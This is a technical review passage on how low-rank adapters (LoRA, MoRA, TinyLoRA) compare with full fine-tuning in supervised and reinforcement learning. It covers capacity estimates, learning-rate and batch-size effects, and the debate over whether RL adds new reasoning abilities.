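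The code test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The mathematics test was GSM8K, which has 1,319 school-level word problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining or four passes over the instruction data.

| Training | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
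| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

In continued pretraining, the gap between full and low-rank fine-tuning widened as the data grew. Full fine-tuning scored 21.8 percent on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, about what the rank-256 adapter scored after 20 billion. The final gap on code is only about six problems out of 164, which makes it much weaker evidence than the gap on mathematics, about 120 problems out of 1,319.

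In instruction tuning, LoRA at rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning on code, where full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7 percent after eight passes. On mathematics, it came within a point of full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues also tested Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of 326,000 examples. With this collection, even rank 16 matched full fine-tuning in conversation, but its best score on GSM8K was 28.0 percent, against 32.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA generally needed about four passes over the collection to perform as well as full fine-tuning did after two.

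The forgetting score is the average of three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5 percent and the rank-256 model 61.7. A model that learns less would be expected to forget less, so comparing models that learned the same amount is more informative. In code instruction tuning, the rank-256 model after four passes had almost the same HumanEval score as the fully fine-tuned model after eight, but its forgetting score was 63.1 percent, compared with 44.6 for the fully fine-tuned model. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning, did not protect against forgetting as low-rank fine-tuning did.

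On mathematical web pages, however, full fine-tuning had the advantage. Both models scored about 62 percent on the forgetting tests after 20 billion tokens, but the fully fine-tuned one had learned far more mathematics. LoRA therefore doesn't always offer a better tradeoff between learning new abilities and keeping old ones.

### Loss curves from rank 1 to rank 512

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over Tulu 3, an instruction dataset, and part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. They tried ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each condition. They compared losses instead of benchmark scores because loss changes smoothly during training, which makes smaller differences easier to detect.

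The loss fell along nearly the same curve with high-rank LoRA as with full fine-tuning, dropping by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps doubled. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first and then fell behind, and those with higher rank did so later. In a one-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, so small differences between the two methods may mean little.

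After an adapter fell behind full fine-tuning, its loss kept falling, but more slowly. Suppose that full fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.02 with each doubling of steps, and that a low-rank adapter lowers it by 0.01 per doubling after step 1,000. By step 4,000, full fine-tuning has lowered the loss by another 0.04. The adapter needs four doublings to match that, so it gets there at step 16,000. If both runs stopped at step 4,000, the gap would look like a limit on what the adapter can learn, although training the adapter for longer would have closed it.

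An adapter must have a lowest achievable loss, since it has a finite number of possible settings. Thinking Machines did not see the loss level off at that minimum in their runs. They measured the extra data and computation that adapters needed, which can still be decisive for a developer with limited amounts of either.

### When a rank-1 adapter should run out of room

If low-rank adapters fall behind full fine-tuning because they run out of storage capacity, that capacity should roughly predict when they fall behind. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Tan and colleagues measured at least 2 bits per parameter in their longest LoRA runs. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter can hold about 6 million bits.

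Adding up the losses from the first pass over a dataset, as in the calculation of excess description length, gives an upper limit on how much information the model would have to store to memorize it. Thinking Machines put the usual loss at around 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter should therefore reach its capacity at about 6 million tokens, or 12,000 answers of 500 tokens each. If each parameter could store 3.4 bits, it would reach capacity at about 10 million tokens.

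This estimate puts the limit early, because a model can do well on new examples without memorizing its training data. If only a tenth of the information in that data were useful for new examples, and the adapter stored only that tenth, it would have room for the useful information from 60 million tokens. Thinking Machines leaves open how much capacity a model needs to learn what applies to new examples.

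The same arithmetic applies to the earlier study. On Llama-2-7B, each unit of rank adds about 2.5 million parameters, which can store about 5 million bits. Memorizing the programming instructions would take about rank 15, and the mathematics instructions about rank 21. The 20 billion tokens used for continued pretraining would take about rank 4,000, nearly the full width of the matrices. This matches the study's broad pattern, in which rank 256 was enough for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

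Limited storage capacity does not explain every result in the table. On code instructions, the rank-64 adapter scored 41.7 percent and full fine-tuning scored 47.0 percent, although the adapter had about four times the capacity it needed to memorize the whole dataset.

### Learning rates that are too low

A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning is usually much too low for LoRA. From tests on 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines estimated that the best rate for LoRA is 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the best multiple seemed to be nearer 15. LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, so the adapter learns slowly at first, and a short run ends before it speeds up. This explains why the multiple is higher for short runs, but not why it is about ten for longer ones. A calculation that treats full-rank LoRA as equivalent to full fine-tuning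 gives a multiple of 64 for a model of width 4,096, far above the observed value.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) shows how too low a learning rate can look like a limit on what a low-rank adapter can learn. Its test requires a model to combine skills and counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds. Full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00005 solved 20.4 percent of the problems, while a rank-32 adapter trained at the same rate solved 4.8 percent. At four times that rate, the adapter solved 17.4 and 17.8 percent in two runs, which is within the normal variation between full fine-tuning runs.

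In *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a rank-128 adapter on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, solved 20.5 percent of mathematics problems at its best learning rate and 13.2 percent at a tenth of that rate. Poorly chosen learning rates are probably common in the literature, since 46 of the 64 papers on LoRA variants that Lee and colleagues checked reported results at a fixed learning rate.

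A learning rate can also be too high. For a comparison on classifying unsafe prompts, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) fixed the learning rates in advance at the usual ratio of ten to one. Both were four times too high for the text-classifying model, which lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. At those rates, ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, so part of that deficit comes from the settings. Biderman and colleagues also found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate. On both instruction datasets, only the best rate they tried brought LoRA to 90 percent of its top score, while full fine-tuning reached 90 percent of its own top score at two or three rates besides the best.

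### Attention-only adapters

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices in their main experiments, and many later researchers did the same. Thinking Machines found that adapting only attention matrices works clearly worse than adapting the MLP matrices, and that adapting both works no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone.

The number of parameters doesn't explain why attention-only LoRA does worse than MLP-only LoRA. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices reached a lower loss than a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices, although they have similar numbers of parameters (about 240 million and 250 million). In Biderman and colleagues' code experiments, too, most of the benefit of adapting every matrix came from the MLP. A comparison between full fine-tuning and attention-only LoRA is therefore weak evidence about the effect of low rank itself.

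One possible reason is that MLP adapters hold more bits per parameter, as Tan and colleagues found. But attention-only adapters also learned more slowly on small datasets, where storage capacity should not matter. Thinking Machines suggest an explanation based on the linear approximation, in which training depends on how strongly the gradients of different examples overlap. The layers with the most parameters, which in these models are the MLP layers, contribute most to this overlap. On this account, an adapter on all the large layers starts out learning much as full fine-tuning does, but an attention-only adapter does not.

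### Large batches

On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as Thinking Machines increased the batch size, the number of examples averaged over for each weight update. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training. At large batch sizes it persisted, and raising the rank did not reduce it. Thinking Machines attributes the gap to LoRA training a product of two matrices, which behaves differently from training one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so developers who can use them may not encounter the problem.

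Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics with LoRA and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. Batch size alone could change accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but the smallest batch was not always the best, which complicates the earlier advice to keep batches small. The pattern was similar at every rank from 32 to 256, in line with the earlier finding that rank doesn't help. Larger datasets allowed larger batches. Lee and Lee did not run full fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much of the effect is specific to LoRA.

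Batch size and learning rate also have to be chosen together. In Lee, Ko and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-3-1B, increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 at a fixed, fairly low learning rate cut LoRA's score from 18.4 to 13.7 percent. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the score stayed between 20.0 and 20.5 percent. Performance declined at still larger batch sizes, whatever the learning rate.

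### How far the two studies can be reconciled

The two studies mostly agree on the central facts. Both found that high-rank LoRA can match full fine-tuning on instruction data, and Thinking Machines accept that LoRA does worse on datasets large enough to resemble pretraining. It is still unclear how much of the earlier gap came from the training settings.

Biderman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for continued pretraining on code, both for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at every rank. This looks much too low for LoRA by the factor-of-ten rule, but the effective step also depends on LoRA's multiplier a/r. Thinking Machines kept a at 32, so dividing by r offset the larger number of terms in BA at higher ranks. Biderman and colleagues set a to twice the rank, so the multiplier is 2 at every rank. At the same learning rate, a rank-256 adapter therefore initially changes the weights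 about 16 times as fast as a rank-16 adapter.

At rank 16, both studies used the same a, so the learning rate was probably about ten times too low. The step size may therefore partly explain the rank-16 adapter's poor result on code and the neat ordering by rank. It is less likely to explain the rank-256 adapter's gap, because that adapter had much larger effective steps. In the mathematics experiment, LoRA had four times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and the gap was wider than on code.

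The batch-size penalty is a less likely explanation. Batches in continued pretraining were large, at almost 800,000 tokens each, but Thinking Machines measured the penalty on a small dataset, and large datasets seem to tolerate large batches. Better settings would probably have narrowed the gaps, especially at low rank. I would still expect a real gap at 20 billion tokens, because even the largest adapter had room for only about a fifteenth of the information in the data.

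### A larger test in 2026

The most thorough later comparison is O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge's *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples. They compared rank-64 LoRA with full fine-tuning at two batch sizes, using the best learning rate they found for each method.

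Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model. With standard settings, the average gap was 0.008 nats per token for the smallest model and 0.003 for the largest (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

A higher rank would probably not have closed even this gap. In tests on two of the models and two of the datasets, raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered the loss by 0.006 to 0.010 nats, and raising it further to 128 changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. O'Neill and colleagues kept the learning rate and the scaling parameter α fixed in these tests, so the effective step size changed with the rank, and the loss may not level off exactly at rank 64.

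Their best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times that for full fine-tuning, rather than ten times. The ratio is approximate because they tried rates about a factor of three apart. Their runs were short, with as few as 80 steps at the largest batch size. They also lowered the learning rate gradually, while Thinking Machines kept it constant. In a separate test, LoRA did clearly worse when they held the learning rate constant at the value that had worked best with a gradual reduction. A developer therefore has to search for LoRA's learning rate and can't rely on a fixed multiple of the rate for full fine-tuning.

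### Rank or number of parameters

Raising LoRA's rank also gives it more parameters, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of parameter count. Several methods raise the rank while keeping the number of trained parameters the same.

Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RandLoRA*, add up many low-rank matrices with frozen random entries and train only scaling factors for their rows and columns. The sum can have full rank. They tested the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 22 image-classification datasets. LoRA at rank 32 averaged 83.7 percent. With the same number of trained parameters, RandLoRA averaged 85.3 percent at rank 384 and 86.0 percent at rank 768. A version restricted to rank 32 scored 83.6 percent, almost the same as LoRA, so the gain depended on the higher rank, not just on the random matrices.

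The gains were much smaller on language models. After training on 170,000 commonsense questions, Llama-3-8B averaged 85.6 percent with RandLoRA and 85.2 with LoRA. With 15,000 questions, LoRA led 83.1 to 81.3. Lee, Ko and colleagues compared LoRA with nine variants, including RandLoRA, on mathematics. With the best learning rate for each, all ten methods finished within 0.84 percentage points of one another.

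*MoRA* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with a single square one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536 parameters, as many as a 256 by 256 matrix contains. Fixed operations shrink the input to fit the square matrix and expand its output again, so the update can have rank 256 instead of 8. The table compares the methods on two mathematics tests and, after continued pretraining, on biomedicine and finance. Each MoRA row has the same number of trained parameters as the LoRA row above it.

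| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 64.6 | 15.1 | 52.3 | 64.0 |
| MoRA | 64.2 | 15.4 | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 67.9 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 67.3 |
| MoRA | 67.9 | 19.2 | 55.4 | 68.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 66.6 | 20.1 | 56.4 | 69.6 |

On mathematics, adding parameters helped much more than increasing the rank. MoRA raised the MATH score only from 15.1 to 15.4, while using 32 times as many parameters raised it to 19.9. On finance, the smaller MoRA adapter did almost as well as a LoRA adapter with 32 times as many parameters. On biomedicine, higher rank and more parameters both helped.

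ReLoRA, which builds up rank by repeatedly merging and restarting, did worse than plain LoRA in the same experiments. At rank 256, ReLoRA scored 57.9 on finance and LoRA scored 67.3. Lialin and colleagues designed ReLoRA on the theory that training is low-rank over short stretches and high-rank only over long ones. Even if that is right, each restart disturbs training, which can hurt performance more than the additional rank helps.

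Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B to memorize 10,000 pairs of random identifiers. Given one identifier, the model had to produce the other, a string of 32 random characters. After 700 training steps, it got 10.7 percent of the characters right with rank-8 LoRA, 87.4 percent with MoRA at the same size, and 100 percent with full fine-tuning. They conclude that low-rank updates limit the model's ability to memorize.

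Limited storage can't be the reason, however, because the identifiers contain at most 1.3 million bits, and a rank-8 adapter on all of this model's matrices has about 20 million parameters, enough for some 40 million bits. LoRA's accuracy was also rising quickly at the last reported step, 900, when it reached 54.2 percent. Rank-256 LoRA got every character right by step 700. The low-rank adapter was learning slowly, and the batches of 1,000 pairs may have slowed it further.

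A high-rank method with the same number of trainable parameters as LoRA can reach a different set of updates, but not one with more dimensions. Where high-rank methods outperform LoRA, their updates may suit the task better or be easier to train. Neither explanation implies that low rank limits learning in general, and the advantage mostly disappears on mathematics and commonsense questions.

### New facts

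Instruction data mostly draws on knowledge already in the model, so new facts should be a harder test of a small adapter. In Back and colleagues' false-statement tests, accuracy rose steadily with rank on datasets of 8,000 to 14,000 tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports diminishing returns. Between rank 2 and rank 64, the loss followed the formula

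loss = c + k × r^b

where b is negative, so a higher rank brings the loss closer to c but never below it. Using a larger pretrained model lowered the loss further, with no plateau across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Back and colleagues found a less regular effect of model size, with clear improvements from 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights and from 8 to 14 billion, but little in between.

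The constant c is the loss that remains however high the rank is raised, with the amount of training held fixed. Full fine-tuning on the same facts might level off at a similar loss, so c is not evidence of a limit specific to LoRA. The experiment also used the same learning rate at every rank, and using the best settings for each rank could give a different curve.

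## Reinforcement learning with very small updates

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of every example answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and receives only a score for each. RL therefore supplies much less information, and it works with far smaller updates than supervised training usually needs.

GRPO, the common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. It computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets a positive weight and each wrong one gets a negative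 weight a third as large. If all four get the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

### One bit per answer

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 32 sampled answers per problem, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, each of which could hold 2 bits or more, so it could store far more than the rewards contained. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek trained with RL and no example answers, wrote 5.3 million answers during training. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result of that training too.

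If the starting model, the problems and the random numbers used for sampling are fixed, the trained weights depend only on the sequence of rewards. Training with 320,000 right-or-wrong rewards can therefore produce at most 2^320,000 different models, which means the rewards supply at most 320,000 bits of information. A supervised dataset supplies that much in 640 answers of 500 tokens, at the usual loss of about one bit per token.

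A reward often carries much less than one bit, because it carries a full bit only when the model is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each reward carries 0.47 bits on average if the model is right 90 percent of the time, and 0.08 bits if it is right 1 percent of the time.

A small adapter can therefore store the information RL supplies, but it may still lack suitable directions for updating the model, or training may fail to use them. When Thinking Machines ran RL on MATH, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices. Limited capacity can't explain this, since an attention adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about a million parameters even at rank 1.

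### Rank 1 in practice

Thinking Machines trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on MATH and on GSM8K. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL itself teaches. At its best learning rate, rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. They also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a set of 103,000 generally harder problems. Training went almost identically at every rank and with full fine-tuning, and scores on AIME, a difficult contest for school students, were similar. In all these runs, the answers grew longer and the models learned to backtrack and check their work.

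Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached the opposite conclusion about rank 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Its average over six mathematics tests stayed at 40.5 percent after training at rank 1, but rose to 42.3 percent at rank 8, 43.9 at rank 16, 42.5 at rank 32 and 44.9 with full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues conclude that RL needs a minimum of expressive power.

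However, their main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, and several of the differences must come from training rather than from limits on which models each method can reach. DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, scored 46.6 percent, higher than full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning can reach every model that DoRA can. PiSSA, which trains as many parameters as LoRA but starts them from the strongest directions of each weight matrix, scored only 0.2 percent. The rank-1 result may also reflect an unsuitable learning rate.

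*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) used the same starting model and found that rank made little difference. After RL on about 1,400 problems, the average score on six reasoning tests was 47.7 percent at rank 4, 48.9 at rank 16 and 47.0 at rank 64. On larger datasets, the LoRA models averaged 48.2 to 50.6 percent, compared with 41.6 to 48.7 for public models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from the same model. Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which favours their models. They suggest that LoRA quickly learns the form of reasoning that earns rewards and leaves the model's knowledge mostly unchanged.

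### How TinyLoRA works

Even rank-1 LoRA trains millions of parameters in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduce TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one. It replaces each weight matrix W by

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

TinyLoRA first splits W into its singular directions and keeps the strongest two. Vᵀ reduces an input to two numbers, its components along the two input directions. Σ holds the strengths of those directions, and U holds the matching output directions. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, freezes U, Σ and V and trains a small matrix between them. With two directions, this takes four parameters per weight matrix. TinyLoRA instead builds the small matrix from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u and trains only the numbers v₁ to v_u that multiply them. Many weight matrices across the network share the same v.

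Suppose the two directions have strengths 5 and 3, u is 1, and P₁ has rows (1, 2) and (0, −1). Setting v₁ to 0.1 then changes W by a matrix that, in terms of those directions, has rows (0.5, 1) and (0, −0.3). Inputs that point in other directions get no correction. Doubling v₁ doubles the change, so TinyLoRA stays in a flat subspace, unlike ordinary LoRA. TinyLoRA is an exact case of θ₀ + Pz, where P combines random numbers with the model's strongest directions.

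Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven weight matrices each, or 196 matrices in total. Training one number per matrix gives 196 parameters, and sharing each number across up to 16 matrices reduces this to 13.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and tuned the learning rate for each adapter size. With 13 parameters, the model scored 91 percent after RL and 83 percent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With 120 parameters, the scores rose to 95 and 84 percent. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters.

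The one-bit argument does not imply that 13 parameters would be enough. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem, produce 90,000 rewards, which could carry up to 90,000 bits. The 13 parameters hold at most 208 bits, about a four-hundredth of that, so most of the rewards must have been redundant or unnecessary for the gain.

Morris and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to how it separates useful information from noise. Across many sampled answers, the features that help solve the problem correlate with high rewards, while the effects of incidental wording cancel out. An example answer in SFT doesn't show which parts are useful, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method.

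The comparison also varies both the training method and the source of the answers, because the SFT answers were not the model's own. Morris and colleagues accept that SFT might behave differently on text the model had written. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some support for this. It trained rank-32 attention adapters to imitate the token probabilities of RL-trained models on 100 problems, and the adapters matched those models on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a test of 500 MATH problems. The adapters were far larger than TinyLoRA's, with 0.27 to 0.49 percent as many parameters as the model, but the result shows that imitation can reproduce RL's gains with very little data.

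### How large the gains are

Morris and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76 percent on GSM8K before training, so training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning adds 15 points. Their results table lists the untrained model at 88.2 percent, which reduces the gain to 3.6 points. They may have taken the 76 percent baseline from the wrong row, since the table lists 76.0 percent for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If 88.2 percent is correct, SFT with 13 parameters lowered the model's score by about 5 points.

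| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, average of six tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 92.2 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 6,272 | 91.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

The first and last rows come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, not the Instruct version. If Morris and colleagues also trained the base model, training 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning. If they trained the Instruct model, as they state, the table lacks that model's starting score. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the untrained Instruct model 75.5 percent on MATH, while the model with 13 trained parameters scored 74.6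 percent on MATH-500. The test sets and prompts differ, but the Instruct model's gain on these problems could be close to zero.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, improved much less with the smallest adapters. It recovered 29 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning with 196 parameters and 80 percent with 100,352. The remaining gap of 4.5 points is weak evidence of a limit, because about two thirds of it comes from a difference of three problems in each of two contests, which have 30 and 40 problems. The full fine-tuning score also comes from another group's training run.

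Scores also depend on how the model chooses its tokens. Zeng and colleagues tested untrained models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and trained models with random sampling. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured scores with both methods before and after training TinyLoRA with GRPO. The table gives their results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B after training on MATH alone.

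| Trained parameters | GSM8K, random sampling | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, random sampling | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 68.8 | 88.0 | 47.5 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 70.3 | 87.9 | 49.3 | 65.6 |
| 4 | 73.3 | 86.9 | 51.0 | 63.9 |
| 8 | 74.5 | 88.3 | 52.6 | 67.2 |

Training a few parameters made randomly sampled answers more reliable but barely changed the greedy ones. Even with 16 trained parameters, the model scored only 79.7 percent on GSM8K with random sampling, less than the untrained model scored with greedy decoding. Much of the gain from very small updates may therefore come from making the model more consistent. On harder problems, full fine-tuning does more than improve consistency. The fully trained model of Zeng and colleagues scored 78.2 percent on MATH-500 with random sampling, compared with 64.6 percent for the untrained model with greedy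 decoding.

GRPO can also miss good settings within a tiny subspace. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced it with a search that tries settings of the parameters, counts how many problems the model solves with each, and uses the counts to choose what to try next. They confined the search to the range that GRPO's steps could cover. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two parameters, the search scored 27 points higher than GRPO on GSM8K and 15 points higher on MATH-500, both with greedy decoding. Both methods used the same adapters and random matrices, so GRPO's lower scores reflect a failure of training, not the limits of two parameters.

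### Qwen and Llama

Llama improves less than Qwen from such small updates. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, it barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85 percent on GSM8K. Among models with about 3 billion weights, Llama scored 60 percent with 100 trained parameters, while Qwen scored 74. In general, Qwen needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama for the same performance.

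Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. It would then have less to learn from RL, and a few parameters could be enough to bring out solutions it had already learned. Prior exposure would also undermine mathematical guarantees about small adapters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to prove limits on how much worse a model trained with RL does on new problems than on its training problems. The simpler bit-counting formula used earlier for supervised training limits this gap to at most 10 percentage points for 208 bits and 7,500 problems, with 95 percent confidence. But the formula assumes that the frozen model doesn't depend on the training problems, which is false if pretraining included them.

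A lack of rewards may also limit Llama. Kulkarni and colleagues found that at the start of training, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 3 percent of the harder MATH problems correctly. In 90 percent of its groups of four answers, all four got the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from them. Qwen2.5-7B answered 42 percent correctly, and 43 percent of its groups had identical rewards. The lack of rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the search method learns from every answer and still finished within two points of GRPO on GSM8K and MATH-500 for Llama.

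Thinking Machines found that training a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters on Llama matched full fine-tuning on the same kind of problems, so Llama's difficulty with a handful of trainable parameters does not extend to ordinary LoRA. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer parameters to reach 95 percent of their peak performance, as in the earlier measurements of intrinsic dimension. They tested only mathematics and leave open whether the pattern holds in other fields.

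### Planted secrets

If RL learns about an answer only through rewards, it should fail to teach a model information that the model never guesses. Tan and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion weights by training the same rank-4 adapter, which has 2.2 million parameters, with either SFT or GRPO. The main task was to read a detail from a short personnel record in the prompt. They also planted some training questions whose answers did not appear in the prompt, such as one asking for a certain user's code, which was "49". GRPO sampled eight answers per question and gave correct answers a reward of 1.

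SFT and GRPO both reached 100 percent on ordinary questions, but GRPO stored none of the information in the secrets. SFT stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 percent of the information in eight-digit identifiers. It stored 4.5 of an identifier's 26.4 bits when the identifier appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times.

GRPO failed because the model almost never guessed the secrets correctly. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, the model sampled 1,536 answers over three passes, and at most ten were correct. On average, encoding the code took 9.1 bits before training and 8.9 bits after, more than the 6.6 bits for a uniform guess. The more often the model had guessed a secret correctly, the more bits GRPO saved. There are 90 million possible eight-digit identifiers, and the model never guessed one correctly. The adapter had ample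 capacity, since all the identifiers together contained less than 1,000 bits.

When a guess has a 1 in 90 chance of being right, its reward carries only 0.09 bits on average, so even for the short codes the reward carries far less than the one-bit limit. A reward that gave partial credit for each correct digit could make the secrets easier to learn, because the model could work out a long identifier one digit at a time, but Tan and colleagues rewarded only exact matches.

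GRPO did store information about answers the model often produced. On three-digit addition, where the model was right 77 percent of the time before training, both SFT and GRPO raised accuracy to about 94 percent. To separate storage from learning to add, Tan and colleagues measured how much better each adapter predicted its training answers than similar unseen ones, then subtracted the same measure for adapters trained on other sums. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO about 57. When the model has already written a complete answer, a small reward is enough to mark it as correct, and training then makes the whole answer more likely. The limit on rewards therefore allows some memorization, but not learning arbitrary facts the model is very unlikely to guess.

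### Whether RL adds abilities

Excess description length covers only supervised training. For RL, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

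For example, suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 20 to 90 percent but lowers it from 2 percent to zero on another. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 11 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues checked that the untrained models were not just guessing final answers. The untrained model had written at least one fully correct solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved. They also found that the untrained models gave reasonable probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. They conclude that current RL reweights reasoning the model can already produce, while training on a stronger model's answers can add new reasoning.

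Zeng and colleagues report contrary evidence from Mistral-Small-24B, which after RL stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the original model on two mathematics contests with up to 128 attempts. Checking and backtracking appeared in almost none of its answers before RL and in about half of them afterwards. The original model might still catch up with more attempts, and it may have scored lower partly because it had trouble following instructions. But the result shows that the crossover Yue and colleagues found does not occur at the same number of attempts for every model.

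*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that RL adds abilities, by improving the single steps a model can already take so that it can combine them into solutions it could not realistically produce before. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time would solve a 30-step problem about once in a billion attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the model solves the 30-step problem 21 percent of the time.

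Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which changes in a model's output produce the accuracy gain from RL. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the gain.

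Making the untrained model favour its likely answers more strongly did not reproduce the gain on AIME, although it helped slightly on MATH-500. Where the two models disagreed, using the untrained model's first choice also recovered much less of the gain than using the trained model's. RL had therefore changed some decisions, not just made the model more consistent. The untrained model could still do nearly all of the reasoning once it was given those decisions. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model.

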